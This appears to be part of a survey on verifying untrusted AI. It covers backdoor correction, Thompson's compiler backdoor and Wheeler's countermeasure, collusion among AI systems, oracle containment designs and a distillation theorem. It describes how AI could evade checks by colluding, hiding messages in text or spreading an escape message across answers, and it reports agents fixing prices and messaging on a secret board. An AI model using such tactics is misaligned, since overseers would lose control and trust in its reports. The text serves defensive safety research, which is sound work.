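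The security proof makes no assumption about the model that the receiver can't test. The model has to be accurate on average, which the receiver can confirm with a modest number of labelled examples. The important assumption is that the right answers lie close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a yes-or-no function built from a limited number of strong patterns, such as a shallow decision tree. For yes-or-no functions, the receiver uses the suspect model only to find which patterns matter, then measures their strength in its own data and builds a clean model from the results.

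Correction can magnify small errors considerably. The basic method for linear functions guarantees answers only to within 20n times the model's usual error, where n is the number of input variables. With 100 variables, a model that is usually accurate to within 0.001 gives corrected answers guaranteed only to within 2, and an attacker can control where in that margin they fall. A more elaborate version magnifies errors less and prevents the attacker from pushing the average answer up or down, provided that the noise in the true data is harmless.

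Like self-correction, the method also requires a model that does not adapt to earlier requests, and few of the questions people ask language models have the necessary structure. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their theorems as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Someone who inspects every line of the source code still relies on the compiler to translate it faithfully.

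Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler built to mistranslate two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it made the program also accept a password known to Thompson. When it compiled a new version of itself, it inserted the code for both tricks. Thompson could then delete the tricks from the compiler's source code, and the compiler would go on reproducing them. He concluded that no amount of checking source code protects someone who runs untrusted code. He had read about the possibility in an Air Force report on Multics, an earlier operating system.

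Twenty-five years later, Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out a test, based on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Suppose a receiver has a compiler, A, and the source code from which A supposedly compiled itself. If the receiver recompiles that source code with A and gets A again, this proves little, because a corrupt compiler also reproduces itself. Wheeler's test brings in an unrelated compiler, T:

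1. Compile A's source code with T. The result, B, consists of different machine instructions from A, because T translates in its own way, but it should behave as the source code prescribes.
2. Compile A's source code again, this time with B, to get C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A is a faithful translation of its source code, A and B are two translations of the same program. Given the same source code to compile, they must produce the same output, so C is identical to A. If A contains hidden code that is not in the source, C will lack that code and will not match A.

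The test assumes that nothing in T, the computers or the program that compares the files would corrupt this particular job. T can be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect the result. But T must interpret the programming language as A's source code requires, and the compiler must give the same output every time it gets the same input. A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. If the source code itself contains a backdoor, A still passes the test, so people still have to read the code. Wheeler gave a formal proof and tried the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

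Wheeler argues that a test can rely on a second compiler even though Knight and Leveson had shown that separately written programs often share mistakes. The programmers in their study made honest mistakes in difficult parts of a specification. Code that selectively corrupts other programs and reproduces itself takes clever, deliberate work, so it is extremely unlikely to appear by accident in the same form in two compilers. The receiver can also repeat the test with several different compilers in the role of T, and an attacker would have to have corrupted all of them to escape detection.

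The test has no direct equivalent for language models. Two companies that train models on the same data do not expect to get the same weights, so a difference between their models would not reveal tampering.

### Would several AI systems collude?

To defeat Wheeler's test, an attacker has to compromise several compilers, but some researchers worry that AI systems would collude without anyone arranging it.

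Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that designers can prevent collusion among AI systems. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints an adapted version of the argument, lists the conditions that help or hinder it. Collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely, deal with one another repeatedly and all know that they are in this situation. It is much harder among many systems with different histories and opposing tasks, especially if they exchange little information and treat each question as a one-off. It is harder still if a single defector can ruin the plan, as when any one of several critics can expose a false answer. Drexler also points out that designers have reasons to want these conditions even apart from preventing collusion, since competing proposals and varied critics improve the answers.

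Critics reply that highly capable systems could gain more by cooperating with each other than by exposing lies for people. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* compares humanity to a tribe that tries to play two colonial powers off against each other. The powers hate each other more than they dislike the tribe, but they negotiate with each other far more often and understand each other far better, so they eventually make a deal at the tribe's expense. The essay adds that AI systems might not need to communicate openly. They could hide messages in ordinary text or, if good reasoners tend to reason alike, predict each other's choices and act on an agreement they had never discussed.

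The disagreement is partly about independence. Suppose twenty critics read a false answer, and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%. If they all reason alike and reach the same decision, that chance is 80%, the same as with a single critic. Drexler proposes making the systems different, but models that learn from much the same text may remain similar in ways that matter. The evidence on shared errors is mixed. More accurate models shared more mistakes in multiple-choice tests but fewer in programming.

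The critics' argument also assumes that the systems have lasting goals and know enough about their situation to see what they could gain by cooperating. Drexler's design is meant to withhold that knowledge and give each system only a narrow task. This seems feasible for a model that answers one question and then stops. It is much harder for agents that work together for weeks, which are the systems companies have the most use for.

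AI agents have already coordinated in tests. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a simulated business competition, run by Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that its "pricing coordination worked". Those agents could make one another offers, so the case does not refute Drexler's proposal to restrict communication. But restrictions can fail. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that in July 2026, thousands of agents that OpenAI was testing in closed environments exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board.

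Collusion is also hard to recognise afterwards. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that shared training data and similar designs can produce the same patterns as deliberate coordination. If two checkers pass the same bad answer, the receiver may not be able to tell whether they conspired or made the same mistake. This matters because replacing one checker with a different model may fix a shared mistake but not a conspiracy that the new model would join.

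### Restricting the answer

Some proposals limit what the source can achieve with an answer, without trying to change its motives. They concern oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle can still influence the world through the people who read its answers. For example, if it is rewarded for predictions that come true, it may choose a self-fulfilling one.

In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only if all the oracles agree. An oracle then gains nothing from a manipulative answer that serves only its own aims, because nobody will read it. As with any unanimity rule, a single oracle can block every answer. The method also fails if the oracles share an aim and can settle on the same manipulative answer.

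In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose two designs that can work with a single oracle. They assume the worst case, in which escaping human control would bring the oracle the highest possible reward and at least one possible answer would persuade people to release it.

A counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Usually the system shuts the oracle down with no reward, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone. An automatic process then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle according to how accurate it was. The oracle therefore has no reason to write anything that would influence a reader.

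The reward also has to favour honest estimates. One suitable rule is to penalise the oracle by the square of its error. Suppose a company's profit will be either 80 or 120, with equal probability. The average penalty is 400 for a forecast of 100 and 500 for a forecast of 110. The oracle does best by reporting the average it expects.

In an experiment with 26 fictional companies, Armstrong and O'Rourke made profits depend on the published forecast. Each company earned 70% of what it would have earned without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast figure. If a company would have earned 6, an oracle rewarded for accurate published forecasts could predict 10.5, and publishing that forecast would make it true, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learns to predict 6. Once people read that forecast, the company earns 7.8, so the forecast is wrong, but the oracle did not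 choose it for its effect on profits.

The design therefore makes predictions less accurate whenever an answer changes the outcome. This is not a drawback for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions, because they hope to prevent what the oracle predicts. It also proposes a variant in which answers are hidden only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning, so the designers don't need to actually hide any.

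A more serious drawback is that the automatic process must be able to score the answer without human help. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, somebody has to run the trial even when nobody has seen the oracle's answer. The oracle also gets little feedback. If the system hides 1% of answers, the oracle gets feedback on only that 1%. When the system hides an answer, the receiver must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might foresee this and predict a world in which people act on the second oracle's answer.

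The other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, such as yes and no. It may still have escape as a goal, but none of the permitted answers would get it out, so it does best by earning the ordinary reward for a good answer. This works only if the oracle tries to maximize the reward for its next answer alone. Otherwise it could spread a dangerous message over many harmless-looking answers.

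Two oracles can do the same. Suppose the designers think any message of five binary digits is safe. Five digits allow only 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five digits and another for the last five, but the full ten digits might be unsafe even if each half was safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore allow this only if the receiver can verify the first half and reward the oracle for it before asking for the second.

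People read the low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so its predictions can still be self-fulfilling. If it names the share that will rise most, investors may buy that share and push up the price. Advice is also hard to reward when nobody can see what would have happened without it. When the question is which research project to fund, the paper suggests paying for both the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then rewarding the oracle based on the difference between their results.

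Both designs assume that the oracle pursues the reward its designers specified. A model that learned a different goal in training could do harm with a single word, for instance by answering "yes" when asked whether a dangerous drug is safe.

### Copying a trusted judge with an untrusted AI's help

*Safe distillation with a powerful untrusted AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proves a theorem about a receiver that wants a whole model from a hostile source. The receiver has a trusted judge, g, which answers yes or no to any question written in n binary digits. The judge might be a careful person who is too slow to answer every question. A powerful AI supplies a program, f, and claims it is a perfect copy of g. A wrong answer to one particular question, chosen at random and unknown to the receiver, would be catastrophic.

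The receiver first has n³ steps to question g, inspect f and talk to the AI. After that, it can no longer consult g, and for each new question it must either trust f or raise a flag, with a little further help from the AI. To win, it must flag the catastrophic question if f gets it wrong. But if the AI is honest and f is a perfect copy of g, the receiver may flag at most 1% of all questions.

According to the theorem, the receiver can win with probability above 98% when n is large enough, even if the AI has unlimited computing power. The theorem requires g to belong to a known family of programs, each of which runs quickly and can be described in n² binary digits.

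In the proof, the receiver puts n³ random questions to g and considers every program in the family that would have given the same answers. A program that differs from g on at least 1/n of all questions passes this test with a probability of at most

(1 − 1/n)^(n³), or about e^(−n²).

The family has at most 2^(n²) members, so the chance that any program this inaccurate passes is at most about (2/e)^(n²), which is practically zero when n is large. All the programs that remain are therefore close to g.

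The receiver trusts f on a new question only if more than 99% of the remaining programs agree with it. There may be too many programs to list, but the AI can count them, and the receiver can verify the counts with interactive proofs. With probability at least 99%, at least 99% of the programs agree with g on the catastrophic question. In that case, if f's answer differs from g's, at most 1% of the programs agree with f, so the AI cannot prove that more than 99% do, and the receiver raises the flag.

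The proof keeps flags on an honest copy below 1% only when n is at least 10,000, and the receiver would then need a trillion answers from g, which is far from practical. The post lists other weaknesses. The AI has to do extremely hard computations, and the receiver still needs its help after putting the copy to use. The theorem allows for only one catastrophic question. It also assumes that the judge's standard has a fairly short description. According to the post, this is plausible for a minimal standard of acceptable behaviour, though perhaps not for human values as a whole.

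The distillation theorem's most important restriction is that the catastrophic question is selected by chance. A hostile AI that could select the question would look for one on which g's answer differs from that of nearly all the remaining programs. If f gave the majority's answer to that question, f would be wrong and the receiver would not flag it. The method for removing backdoors does let the attacker choose the input, but it requires the right answers to follow a known mathematical form, whereas the distillation theorem allows almost any compact program as the judge.
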